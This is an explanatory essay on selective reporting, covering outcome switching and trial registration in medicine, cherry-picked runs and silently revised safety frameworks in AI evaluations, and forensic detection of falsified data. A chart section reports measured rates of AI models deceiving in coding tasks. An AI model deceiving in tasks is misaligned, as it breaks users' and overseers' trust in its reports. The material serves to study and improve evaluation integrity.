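*Outcome switching* means replacing a study's planned main outcome with a different one when reporting the results. Suppose a company plans to judge a drug by patients' depression scores after eight weeks. The scores turn out no better than on placebo, but patients on the drug slept better in week four, so the article presents sleep in week four as the main result. The sleep data are real, but if the company measured 20 unrelated outcomes and the drug had no effect on any of them, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent significance test is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. A reader who doesn't know about the other 19 will mistake a chance result for an effect of the drug.

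*Trial registration* is meant to prevent selective reporting. Before enrolling the first patient, researchers enter the trial in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov and state how many patients they will recruit, which outcome matters most, and how and when they will measure it. The database records the date and keeps earlier versions of the entry, so anyone can compare the published article with the original plan. In other fields, including AI, registering a study plan in advance is usually called *preregistration*.

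The registry's copy matters because the researchers don't control it. If a company keeps the only copy of its plan, it can edit, lose or misremember the plan, and nobody can prove what the original was. The FDA can check more than a registry can, because it also receives the results and can inspect the records behind them.

Registering a trial's planned outcomes does little if nobody compares the plan with the published article. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared the two for every trial published in five leading medical journals over several months. All five journals had endorsed a reporting guideline that requires authors to explain any change of outcome. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal, and the journals published only 23 of those letters. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* recounts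 that the articles omitted 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so, or about five of each per trial. Some of the researchers who replied to Goldacre and colleagues thought it acceptable to choose outcomes after a trial had begun. The researchers had filed plans, as the journals required, but neither they nor the editors treated the plans as binding, so most of the researchers were not hiding something they knew to be wrong.

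A legal duty to report results has not solved the problem either. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. In a 2020 article in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported that sponsors had posted results for 64 per cent of the 4,209 trials they checked, including 41 per cent on time. The FDA could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day, but it had not yet fined anyone.

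Registered Reports remove much of the temptation to report results selectively. A journal sends the study plan to reviewers before the researchers collect any data, and if the reviewers approve it, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary articles and 44 per cent of the Registered Reports. Psychologists may choose the format for their riskier ideas, and many of the Registered Reports were replications, so the format may not account for the whole difference. Even so, 96 per cent seems too high to reflect how often psychologists' hypotheses are correct.

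### The best of ten runs

In AI safety testing, developers are usually tempted to report low scores, and repeating a test costs little. Suppose a developer gives a model 50 dangerous tasks and has promised stronger safeguards if it completes 25 per cent or more of them. The model has a 30 per cent chance of completing each task, so the test should trigger those safeguards. But language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same model may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next.

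A quarter of 50 is 12.5, so the model stays below the threshold if it completes 12 tasks or fewer. If X is the number it completes, the binomial formula gives:

P(X ≤ 12) = Σ (from k = 0 to 12) C(50, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(50 − k) ≈ 0.223

A developer that runs the test once and reports it honestly will therefore miss the danger about 22 per cent of the time. If it runs the test ten times, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one score falls below the threshold, because the chance that all ten reach it is (1 − 0.223)^10, or about 8 per cent. The lowest score will typically be about 20 per cent. If the developer publishes only the lowest-scoring run, the score is real, but most of the time the reader will draw the wrong conclusion.

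If the developer must instead report all ten runs, readers will usually see two or three scores below the threshold and seven or eight above it, and they can take the average. The ten runs amount to 500 attempts, and a model with a true rate of 30 per cent has only about a 0.6 per cent chance of completing fewer than 125 of them.

The developer also has to say in advance how it will combine the runs, because a company that picked its rule after seeing the scores could make the model either pass or fail. For example, it might flag a model if any one of the ten runs reaches 25 per cent. That rule would almost never miss this model, but it would also flag a model with a true rate of 20 per cent, which is under the threshold, 87 per cent of the time.

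The calculation assumes that the model has the same chance of completing each task. If it always completes some tasks and never completes others, its scores will vary less from run to run, and the developer will gain less by picking the lowest. But besides rerunning the same test, developers can change the instructions, the tools, the time limit or the version of the model, and each change gives them another score to choose from.

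Selective reporting can happen without anyone intending it. A team might get an alarmingly high score, suspect a bug, find one, fix it and run the test again. If the next score is reassuring, nobody looks for a bug. Each step is reasonable, but the team's results end up biased toward reassuring scores.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that companies have already tested several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, and worry that the same could happen in safety testing. The best-known case again involves Llama 4. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Shivalika Singh and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta had tried on LMArena before the release. LMArena disputed the paper's conclusions.

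### What AI developers leave out

STREAM (a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) lists the information a reader would need to notice this kind of selection. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria and covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. The criteria call for the developer to state which version of the model it tested, how many times it ran each test, how uncertain the scores are, whether it tried other test conditions and what happened under them. The developer should also say which results would have led it to a different conclusion, and whether it decided this before seeing the scores.

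*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed then available. The paper compared them on 23 criteria, 7 of which no report met. None gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or a concrete description of the results that would have changed the conclusion. Coverage also varied from test to test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, while the Gemini report never met more than 5 of 19.

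One of their examples shows how much a result can depend on a detail of the test. OpenAI gave o3 a set of virology questions in which the model had to pick the one correct answer. It scored 59 per cent, the same as an older model, o1, so it appeared to be no more capable. SecureBio, the organisation that designed the questions, later tested both models on a harder version in which they had to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI was not hiding a bad result. But a company that had both sets of scores could have published whichever it preferred.

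The three reports came out before the standard did, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. Anthropic's September 2026 card fits that impression, since it includes thresholds and human averages for some of its biological tests. The wider public record is much less detailed. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gathers published scores from leaderboards, papers and developers, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and flags what is missing. In 96.5 per cent of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to run the test again. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied on average 16.6 per cent of these settings and the developers supplied none.

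Readers can seldom compare a published score with another organisation's, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs. Of the 181 groups of scores that Reuel and colleagues compared across organisations, 94 contained scores that differed by more than their 5 per cent threshold. Differences in set-up could explain many of these disagreements, but readers can't tell whether they do when the settings aren't reported. The tool covers only what its sources contain, so some details it counts as missing may have been published elsewhere, such as in a PDF. Most of the scores also measure general abilities, and safety benchmarks were less likely than others to have results only from the developer.

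Even a complete list of scores leaves out the conditions under which the testers worked. The *Audit Cards* proposal would have evaluators disclose these, including their computing budget, their access to data, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. If an outside tester with three days and a restricted version of the model finds nothing dangerous, readers need to know about both limits to interpret the result.

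Sometimes the developer publishes no safety results at all. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 AI agents on the market, found that the developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety testing. Some developers of large models also published safety documentation late or not at all that year. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card some weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). xAI released Grok 4 in July and its card in August. Also in July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed at least ten biological and chemical evaluations for Claude 4 Opus and none for DeepSeek's R1.

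Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model, so failing to publish one now carries legal as well as reputational risk. The largest developers must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, and the law forbids materially false statements about those risks. But companies still choose most of what goes into the summary. A company could report only the lowest of ten risk scores, and the number it published would still be accurate.

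### Changing the promise instead of the result

Most large developers set thresholds like the one in the worked example through a *safety framework*, a published policy that states which abilities would count as dangerous, how the company will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Companies revise these documents, and a reader who sees only the latest version may not know that the company once promised something stricter.

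In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers change their safety frameworks without clearly disclosing the changes. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever each company had published about its changes. For twelve revisions, Zhu traced each commitment from the old text to the new one and checked whether a reader of the company's own account would learn of the change. Companies had published accounts of eight of these revisions, which together contained 392 substantive changes. The accounts failed to clearly identify 252 of them (64 per cent). These include changes announced only vaguely, as when a company said it had made its safeguard requirements "less prescriptive" without saying which requirement had changed or how. The accounts gave no hint of 118 changes (30 per cent of the 392). xAI published no account of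 its four revisions.

Across all twelve revisions, 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. In their accounts of the revisions, companies did not clearly identify 70 per cent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for example, once defined a dangerous level of AI research ability partly as doubling the pace of progress seen in 2020–2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number, but the company announced that it had "sharpened" its levels.

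Zhu wrote the coding rules, used Claude models to apply them and settled the disputed cases alone, so no second person has checked the coding independently. Two other Claude models coded a small sample of the commitments. They often disagreed with Zhu about whether an announcement was clear or vague, but where a company had published an account of its changes, they agreed with Zhu 94 per cent of the time on whether it mentioned a given change. The 30 per cent figure is therefore more reliable than the 64 per cent one. Zhu had no comparable figures from other industries and draws no conclusions about motive; the people who write a list of changes may simply be proudest of the new parts.

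A company that says how it wants to be judged, then changes the standard without telling readers, is doing something much like outcome switching. But researchers who switch outcomes have normally seen their data, whereas a company may revise its framework before testing anything, and should revise it when a test goes out of date. The resemblance is closest when the company already knows how its next model scored. Outsiders can't tell when this is the case, which is a good reason to record the date of each test as well as each revision.

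Zhu could do the study because other people had kept copies of the documents. Fourteen of the files came from the Internet Archive, and nine times a company had replaced a document with an altered text under the same version label or web address. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance document, so the public can read that document's list of changes but can't check it. Anthropic is also the only one of the twelve companies to publish *redlines*, full copies of the framework with every change marked. It did so for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which made 86 substantive changes, including 26 new commitments.

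Regulators already ask for something close to this. California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days and explain how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy both rules without listing the individual changes. Zhu would require such a list, showing whether each change strengthens or weakens the commitment, and points out that a redline would do this automatically. That seems an easy fix, although a reader of a long redline would still have to find the few edits that matter.

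### Registering AI tests in advance

Several groups have proposed that AI evaluators preregister their tests, as medical researchers do. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) recommends preregistration for general-purpose AI, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said it preregisters some of its work. Few others seem to do so. In Reuel and colleagues' data, the field for a preregistration link was empty for every benchmark.

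*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out the most detailed procedure. Evaluators first decide what they want to learn, which tests to use and how to analyse the scores. They then deposit this plan in a repository that records the date, with access either public or limited to a group such as a review board. They may depart from the plan once testing starts, but their final report must describe and explain each departure. McCaslin and colleagues offer a sample rule that a developer could lodge with government institutes. The rule puts a model in a higher risk tier if at least three of five warning signs appear. One of these signs is that the model beats the average human expert on at least two benchmarks.

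A team can test an existing AI model before registering its test plan, a problem that drug trials mostly do not have. When researchers register a trial, they have not yet treated the patients, so they cannot know the results. An AI team could run its test ten times, register the most flattering set-up, and then run that set-up again as though it had planned it in advance.

To address this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that scientists who use language models to analyse data register the whole procedure, then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this on two tasks in which any positive finding had to be false. In one, models had to spot AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before such text was widely available. They tried 11 combinations of instructions and settings on 20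 models. A combination that produced a false finding on one model failed to do so on the next about 73 per cent of the time. The researchers had also registered their own study in advance, and on the first eligible model released afterwards, the false finding disappeared in 6 of 7 cases.

A developer cannot wait for the next model before deciding whether a new one is safe. It can instead fix the tests while it has only the previous model, and file the plan before it finishes training the new one. Nobody has yet shown that this works for dangerous abilities, which differ from labelling peer reviews, but it would at least prevent the developer from choosing tests after seeing the new model's results.

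One objection to registering tests in advance is that tests change during training. A model may learn to solve every task on the list, or a team may discover halfway through that better tools double its score, and it would be foolish to keep using a weak test just because the team had registered it. Carro and colleagues answer that a plan only has to make changes visible. They also suggest deciding beforehand which tests will track progress during development and which are reserved for the finished model. The team could then run the first group as often as it liked and would have to report the full number of runs only for the second. This seems to me a sound way to keep records, but it depends on honest labels, since a team could call a disappointing final run a development run. An automatic log of every run, kept by someone outside the team, would make that harder.

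A second worry is that a detailed plan could help someone make a weapon. If it lists the laboratory steps that a model must master before its developer becomes alarmed, readers can learn which steps matter. Developers may also fear that published test questions will end up in training data. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer withhold such details from the public if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms in the report that it has seen them.

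A developer that trusts nobody with the plan could publish a *cryptographic hash* of it, a short string of characters computed from the text. The string reveals nothing useful about a long document, but if the developer later shows the plan to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the string and confirm that the text is unchanged. However, a developer could publish hashes of ten different plans and later reveal only the one that suited its results, so whoever keeps the register has to count the plans as well as date them.

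Preregistration also takes time, and some developers have given their safety teams only days to test a model. Carro and colleagues concede that their procedure suits neither very short deadlines nor open-ended exploration, such as searching for unknown weaknesses. They think it is worth the effort when other people will rely on the results as evidence. Developers use test results this way when they decide whether to release a model. They can also reuse much of a plan for the next model.

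The hardest objection to answer is that people may mistake completeness for rigour. A developer could register a weak test, run it exactly as planned, report all ten scores with their margins of error and meet every reporting requirement, even though the result means very little. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet their standard even if its evaluations are badly flawed, and that nobody should use the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Their defence is that a full report gives a critic enough detail to see that the test was weak. That works only if a critic has the time and expertise to read it, and even journals with editors, reviewers and a public registry to consult published the 58 misreported trials that the COMPare team found.

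## Detecting manipulated images, data and charts

Outsiders have uncovered many false results without entering a laboratory. They look for things that honest work should not produce, such as the same photograph under two labels or an average that no set of answers could give. These anomalies show where to look and can establish that published data are wrong, but finding out why usually takes an investigation. In *Tools of the data detective*, Crone and Green (2025) review the statistical methods and warn that an anomaly alone is not enough to conclude that anyone committed misconduct. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, a study of spine surgery trials, makes the same point.

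### Duplicated images

Biologists often publish photographs as data. A *Western blot*, for example, is an image in which dark bands show that particular proteins are present. If a paper uses one blot for two different experiments, it lacks a real image for at least one of them.

In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016), Bik, Casadevall and Fang checked 20,621 papers published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. Elisabeth Bik examined every paper by eye, and Casadevall and Fang independently reviewed the duplications she suspected. The team counted a paper only if all three agreed, which they did for about 90 per cent of the papers she flagged. They counted 782 papers, or 3.8 per cent of the total, and sorted them by the most serious problem in each.

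| Category | What the reader sees | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple duplication | The same image stands for two experiments | 230 |
| Duplication with repositioning | Two images overlap, but one is shifted, rotated or flipped | 356 |
| Duplication with alteration | Someone has copied, added or covered parts of an image | 196 |

Simple duplications are the most likely to be honest mistakes, since anyone can insert the wrong file. Rotating an image or copying a band takes some effort, so Bik and colleagues think the other two categories are somewhat more likely to involve misconduct, though they could not determine intent in any of the three. A researcher who photographs overlapping parts of one slide and then mislabels the files would produce a duplication in the second category without meaning to deceive anyone.

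The true rate of false data is probably higher than 3.8 per cent, because the team did not check graphs or look for images reused from other papers, and they don't know how many duplications they missed. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* lists later surveys that found problems in from 6.1 per cent of the articles checked in one journal to more than 25 per cent in another, and itself reports 40 per cent for animal studies of one type of stroke. These surveys covered different fields and used different criteria, so they are not evidence of a trend. Journals may be able to reduce the problem by inspecting images before publication. The *Journal of Cell Biology*, which does this, had a rate of 0.3 per cent in Bik's sample, while the worst journal had 12.4 per cent. Some of that gap may come from differences in how many images each journal prints.

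Publishers now use software to look for duplicated images. The American Society for Microbiology describes its choice of one program in *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*. Such programs can compare the images in a manuscript with each other and with those in earlier publications, which nobody could search from memory. In 2023 the biologist Sholto David checked the journal *Toxicology Reports* by eye and then with Imagetwin. He found duplications in 115 papers, 41 of which he had missed by eye, so an experienced checker missed at least 36 per cent of the affected papers. David's figures do not give the program's own miss rate, because nobody knows how many duplications both he and the program missed.

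Screening programs also raise false alarms, so an editor has to check every paper they flag. Suppose 4 per cent of papers contain a duplication, and a program catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 papers, it will flag 36 that contain a duplication and 48 that don't. If an author generates a new image with AI, the program may have no original to match it against.

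### Impossible averages

Readers can check some numbers with a calculator. Suppose 28 people rate their mood from 1 to 7 and a paper reports an average of 5.19. The ratings are whole numbers, so their total must also be a whole number. A total of 145 gives 145/28, or 5.18, and a total of 146 gives 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so the paper contains an error.

The *GRIM test* (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced in *The GRIM Test*, checks whether a reported average is possible given the number of answers behind it. With N whole-number answers, the possible averages are 1/N apart. Papers usually give averages to two decimal places, so when N is below 100, some values are impossible. If 28 people give one answer each, only about 28 in every 100 values are possible, so an invented average would pass by chance about 28 per cent of the time.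 If each person's score is the average of four answers, the overall average covers 112 answers, and the test can no longer rule out any value.

Brown and Heathers looked at 260 psychology articles and could apply the test to 71 of them. Of these, 36 had at least one impossible average and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received it for nine. All nine articles had at least one reporting error, and three needed extensive corrections.

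Most of these errors probably have ordinary explanations. If one of the 28 people skipped the mood question, the average could be 140/27, which is 5.19, and the author simply failed to mention the missing answer. A long run of impossible numbers is harder to explain. *Statistical heartburn* applied GRIM and a related test for standard deviations to four papers from Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell. Nearly all the averages came from groups of fewer than 100 people, which made them easy to test, and the paper reported about 150 inconsistencies of various kinds. Cornell later found that Wansink had committed academic misconduct. He denied fraud and intentional misreporting.

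### Patient records

Medical trials allow another check on published numbers. If researchers assign patients to two groups at random, the groups should differ in age, weight and so on only by chance. Differences much larger or smaller than chance would produce suggest that something went wrong. The anaesthetist John Carlisle used this idea in 2012 to question one researcher's trials, and *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* reports that a later investigation led to 172 retractions. But the method also picked out PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, in which staff had mistakenly not assigned everyone individually at random. The researchers retracted their paper and published a corrected one.

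Carlisle then tested how much more he could find with the *individual patient data*, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), he assessed all 526 trials sent to that journal between February 2017 and March 2020. He found false data in 6 of the 373 trials without a spreadsheet (2 per cent) and 67 of the 153 with one (44 per cent). He judged 40 of the 153 so badly flawed that he called them "zombies".

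That comparison exaggerates the effect of the spreadsheets, because Carlisle did not ask for them at random. At first he asked only when a trial looked suspicious. From early 2019 the journal asked routinely, but only for trials from the countries that submitted the most. Even so, suspicion of particular trials cannot explain much of the result. After the change, the share of trials with spreadsheets rose from 5 to 65 per cent, and the share in which Carlisle found false data rose from 4 to 29 per cent. Of the 137 spreadsheets he examined under the routine policy, 59 (43 per cent) contained false data.

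A second problem is that Carlisle made the judgments alone and knew who the authors were. The 44 per cent is also not a rate of fraud, because he counted any false data, including wrong calculations and impossible values, whether or not anyone had intended it. The journal published two of the trials after working with the authors to correct what looked like minor, unintentional errors.

Spreadsheets helped Carlisle because they contain thousands of values, and it is hard to invent that many that look natural. He coloured repeated values, plotted columns in their original order and counted how often each final digit appeared. In one file he noticed repeated sequences of numbers only at the paper's fourth revision, after hours of editing. The authors said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. Carlisle's older method would have missed most of the false data, because 61 of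 the 73 affected trials had unremarkable group averages.

### The Francesca Gino case

The best-known recent case based on spreadsheet evidence involved Francesca Gino, who studied dishonesty at Harvard Business School. She has always denied falsifying or fabricating data.

In 2021, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, three business-school professors who write the blog Data Colada, examined her work with a group of anonymous researchers, and that autumn they sent Harvard a report on four papers. *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023) explains their case about an experiment from 2010. The experimenters paid 101 people for solving puzzles and then asked them to report their earnings on a form. According to the published paper, 79 per cent of those who signed at the bottom overstated how many puzzles they had solved, compared with 37 per cent of those who signed at the top.

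The data were online, in a spreadsheet sorted by experimental group and then by participant number. Eight rows in the two signing groups were duplicated or out of order, and the bloggers knew of no way to sort the file that would produce that arrangement. All eight had extreme values that favoured the paper's hypothesis.

They then examined the smaller files that make up an Excel file. One of these, *calcChain*, lists the order in which Excel works out the formulas. If someone moves a row, its formula keeps its old place in the list. Row 70, for instance, held participant 7 in the group that signed at the bottom. In calcChain, its formula came between those of participants 3 and 10, who were in a control group that did not sign. Participant 7 would fit there in numerical order, so the bloggers concluded that someone had moved the row from one group to another by hand. They found similar traces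 for five other rows. One of those seemed to have moved within its own group, which would not have changed the results, and the bloggers conceded that they might not fully understand what calcChain recorded. They also could not tell from the list who had moved any row.

Harvard could go further because it had Gino's files and could interview people. Isaac's *Harvard Business School Investigation Report Recommended Firing Francesca Gino* describes an 11-month investigation by a committee of three professors, which also hired an outside forensic firm. In March 2023 the committee concluded that Gino had committed misconduct "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" and recommended dismissing her. Gino had blamed either honest errors, probably by research assistants, or tampering by someone who wished her harm, but the committee found neither explanation convincing. Her lawyer called the investigation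 "a charade" and pointed out that no co-author or assistant whom Harvard interviewed believed she had changed the data. He added that the forensic firm had not claimed to prove her guilt.

For a 2020 study, Harvard obtained the original answers stored on the survey platform. *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* (Simmons, 2024) compares them with the data Gino had posted online and finds differences in 168 rows. In 104 of those rows, the changes affected the study's main measure, which was how morally "impure" people felt after reading about a networking event. Data Colada had already guessed the pattern from the posted file, because some participants' ratings clashed with what they had written. In that file, one participant wrote that the event made them feel "dirty" but had the lowest possible rating for dirtiness, while the rating stored on the platform was the highest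 possible.

Gino argued that the posted data might be real and that someone might have altered the platform's copy. Simmons replied that the ratings in the platform's copy match the participants' words, so anyone who altered it would have had to turn nonsensical data into sensible data. I find this persuasive evidence that the platform's copy is the original, though it does not show who changed the posted data. Gino was suing Simmons and his fellow bloggers at the time, so he was not neutral, but Harvard's list of the altered rows is public and anyone can repeat the comparison.

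Harvard put Gino on leave in June 2023, and she sued in August. In May 2025 Harvard revoked her tenure and ended her employment, according to Carapezza (2025) in *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*. By then the two sides were also arguing about another spreadsheet. Gino had announced in autumn 2023 that she had found the correct data for the puzzle study and that Harvard had used the wrong file.

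Harvard copied Gino's laptop in 2021, when the investigation began, and again in 2024. Simonsohn (2026), in *Metadata Falsificada*, summarises what the university's forensic expert reported about the two copies. The 2024 copy contained a file that the 2021 copy did not. Excel's record dated the file's last change to 23 September 2023, while the laptop's file system dated it to July 2010. Ordinary saving and copying can make the file system's date later than Excel's but not earlier, so the expert concluded that someone had backdated the file. The laptop's log also showed that a USB drive was connected on the September date and that the new file had replaced an older one with the same name. In a sworn statement, Gino denied that she or anyone acting for her had fabricated a file or destroyed evidence. She said the file was genuine and that she had found it among materials from her old office.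 The expert could make the comparison only because Harvard had sequestered a copy of the laptop's data at the start of the investigation.

Judge Myong Joun dismissed all eight of Gino's claims against Harvard in early November 2026. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) quotes his view that Harvard's decision had "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis". The school had adopted a new misconduct policy as it began looking into her work, and he wrote that this timing deserved scrutiny. He stressed that he was not deciding whether Gino had committed misconduct.

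*Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) reports that Gino has asked the judge to revive her breach of contract claim. She argues that three of the four papers were too old under Harvard's six-year limit, and that for the fourth, Harvard relied on a timeline of computer files that its own expert disagreed with. The court has not yet ruled on Harvard's defamation counterclaim or its request for sanctions over evidence it says she destroyed.

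### The Duke cancer predictions

Checking a complicated analysis can mean rebuilding it from scratch. In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University reported that they could predict which chemotherapy drug would work for a patient. They trained a program to tell drug-sensitive laboratory cancer cells from resistant ones by their gene activity, then applied it to patients' tumours. Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the method and asked two statisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to look into it.

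The Duke papers did not describe the analysis fully enough for anyone to repeat it, so Baggerly and Coombes tried one procedure after another on the available data until they could reproduce the published lists of genes. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2010) reports the results, with supplements documenting their checks for each drug.

Several of the lists matched only if they shifted every gene by one row, so Duke had published the genes next to the right ones. For some drugs, the sensitive and resistant labels were reversed, which could have steered patients towards the drug least likely to help them. Some of the tumour samples for doxorubicin appeared more than once, and a few of these were labelled sensitive in one place and resistant in another. The list for cisplatin had four entries that the software did not produce, and the study's chips could not measure two of them.

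Baggerly and Coombes described these as simple errors and did not accuse anyone of fraud. Duke was already using the predictions to choose treatments in three clinical trials. It suspended the trials in 2009 but restarted them after a review by outside experts, who had not seen the statisticians' latest critique. The trials stopped for good only after the newsletter *The Cancer Letter* reported in 2010 that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes Scholar.

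In 2015 ORI found that Potti had falsified data, and he settled without admitting or denying the findings. In one grant application, he had written that 6 of 33 patients responded to a drug when only four had enrolled and none had responded. An outsider would have needed the enrolment records to discover this, because the gene lists could not reveal it. The shifted rows may well have been an accident, but they were just as dangerous to a patient.

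### Pass rates and charts in AI reports

AI safety reports contain few photographs, so image screening is of little use for checking them. GRIM is more useful, because many tests produce a count of tasks passed. If a developer says that its model solved 46 per cent of 40 tasks, with one attempt at each, the figures are inconsistent. Solving 18 tasks would give 45 per cent, and 19 would give 47.5 per cent.

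As in psychology, the explanation may be innocent but still worth knowing. For example, the developer may have dropped one task because it crashed, leaving a score of 18 out of 39, or 46 per cent. A reader who spotted this would have found an undisclosed exclusion, and could ask whether the model had been close to solving the missing task.

However, the test cannot rule out any whole percentage once there are 100 tasks. Repeated attempts cause the same problem with fewer tasks. Five attempts at each of the 40 tasks make 200 attempts, and 92 successes would give exactly 46 per cent. Partial credit also causes this problem. The reader must also know the number of tasks and attempts, which are often not published with the scores. A developer could also defeat the test by rounding.

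Other statistical checks transfer even less well. *Benford's law* predicts that in many sets of numbers, the leading digit *d* appears with frequency log₁₀((*d* + 1)/*d*), so about 30 per cent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. Accountants use it to look for fraud. Crone and Green note that it needs at least 250 observations, ideally ranging from 1 to 100,000, and does not work on data that follow a bell curve. A table of percentages from a system card meets none of these conditions.

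Charts are easier to check, at least when the numbers are printed on them. When OpenAI presented GPT-5 in August 2025, it showed a bar chart of scores on a coding test. The bar for an older model, o3, was labelled 69.1 per cent but was the same height as the bar for GPT-4o, labelled 30.8. The chart also mistakenly made GPT-5 without extended reasoning look better than o3, by giving its score of 52.8 per cent a taller bar.

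A second chart, on safety, gave rates of deception in coding tasks as 50.0 per cent for GPT-5 and 47.4 per cent for o3, but GPT-5's bar was much shorter. This time the label was wrong, and the correct figure was 16.5 per cent. The mistake made the new model look worse, which counts against the idea that OpenAI drew the charts to deceive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the affair a "mega chart screwup", and the charts in the company's written announcement were correct. Viewers caught both errors within hours because the bars and labels disagreed. If a bar had matched its incorrect label, they would have needed another source for the number to catch the error.

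### Running the test again

Outsiders can avoid most of this detective work if they can run the test themselves. Their score will differ somewhat from the developer's by chance. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of solving each of 40 tasks, two runs will differ by more than 10 percentage points nearly a third of the time, even if neither result is manipulated. Chance differences are usually smaller on a test with more tasks. A gap much larger than chance would usually produce needs an explanation.

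In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no other model had passed 2 per cent. Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 and got about 10 per cent. Epoch's test used 290 problems, too many for chance to explain a difference that large.

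Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have scored higher because it gave the model more computing time or better tools, or because it used an earlier set of 180 problems. OpenAI staff said that they had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use, and the organisers of another benchmark, ARC-AGI, confirmed that it was not the model they had tested in December. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score, from a run with less computing, that was close to Epoch's. So the 25 per cent may have been accurate for a model that the public never received.

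Critics also worried because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only after the December announcement. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch's low score for the released model does not show whether OpenAI kept that agreement, because a re-run measures only the model's performance, not how the model was trained.

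Anyone re-running a test also needs some assurance about which model they are testing. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran a small AI company, announced Reflection 70B, calling it the best open model in the world. It was a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and anyone could download it. The 99.2 per cent score he reported on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, looked odd from the start. Hugh Zhang, an AI researcher, pointed out that more than 1 per cent of the benchmark's official answers were probably wrong, so a model that solved every problem correctly should have scored lower.

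The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the downloaded model and found it worse than the Llama model it was based on. Shumer said the upload had gone wrong, and he gave testers access to a version on a private server. That version did better, though not as well as he had claimed, and the testers could not confirm which model they were testing. Some users thought it was Anthropic's Claude because of how it answered questions about itself. Shumer apologised for getting ahead of himself. His collaborator, Sahil Chaudhary, denied ever passing off Claude as Reflection, and weeks later published an account blaming some of the inflated results on errors in the scoring code.

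Tests of the downloaded copy were more conclusive than tests of the server, because everyone who had the copy could confirm that they were testing the same file, whereas a company can change the model on a server between one question and the next. Outsiders can test most leading models only through a server. They have even less access for the tests that matter most to safety, since developers often run those on a version without safeguards that they do not offer to the public. An outsider who asks the public version about biological weapons will mostly measure how often it refuses.

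### Asking for transcripts

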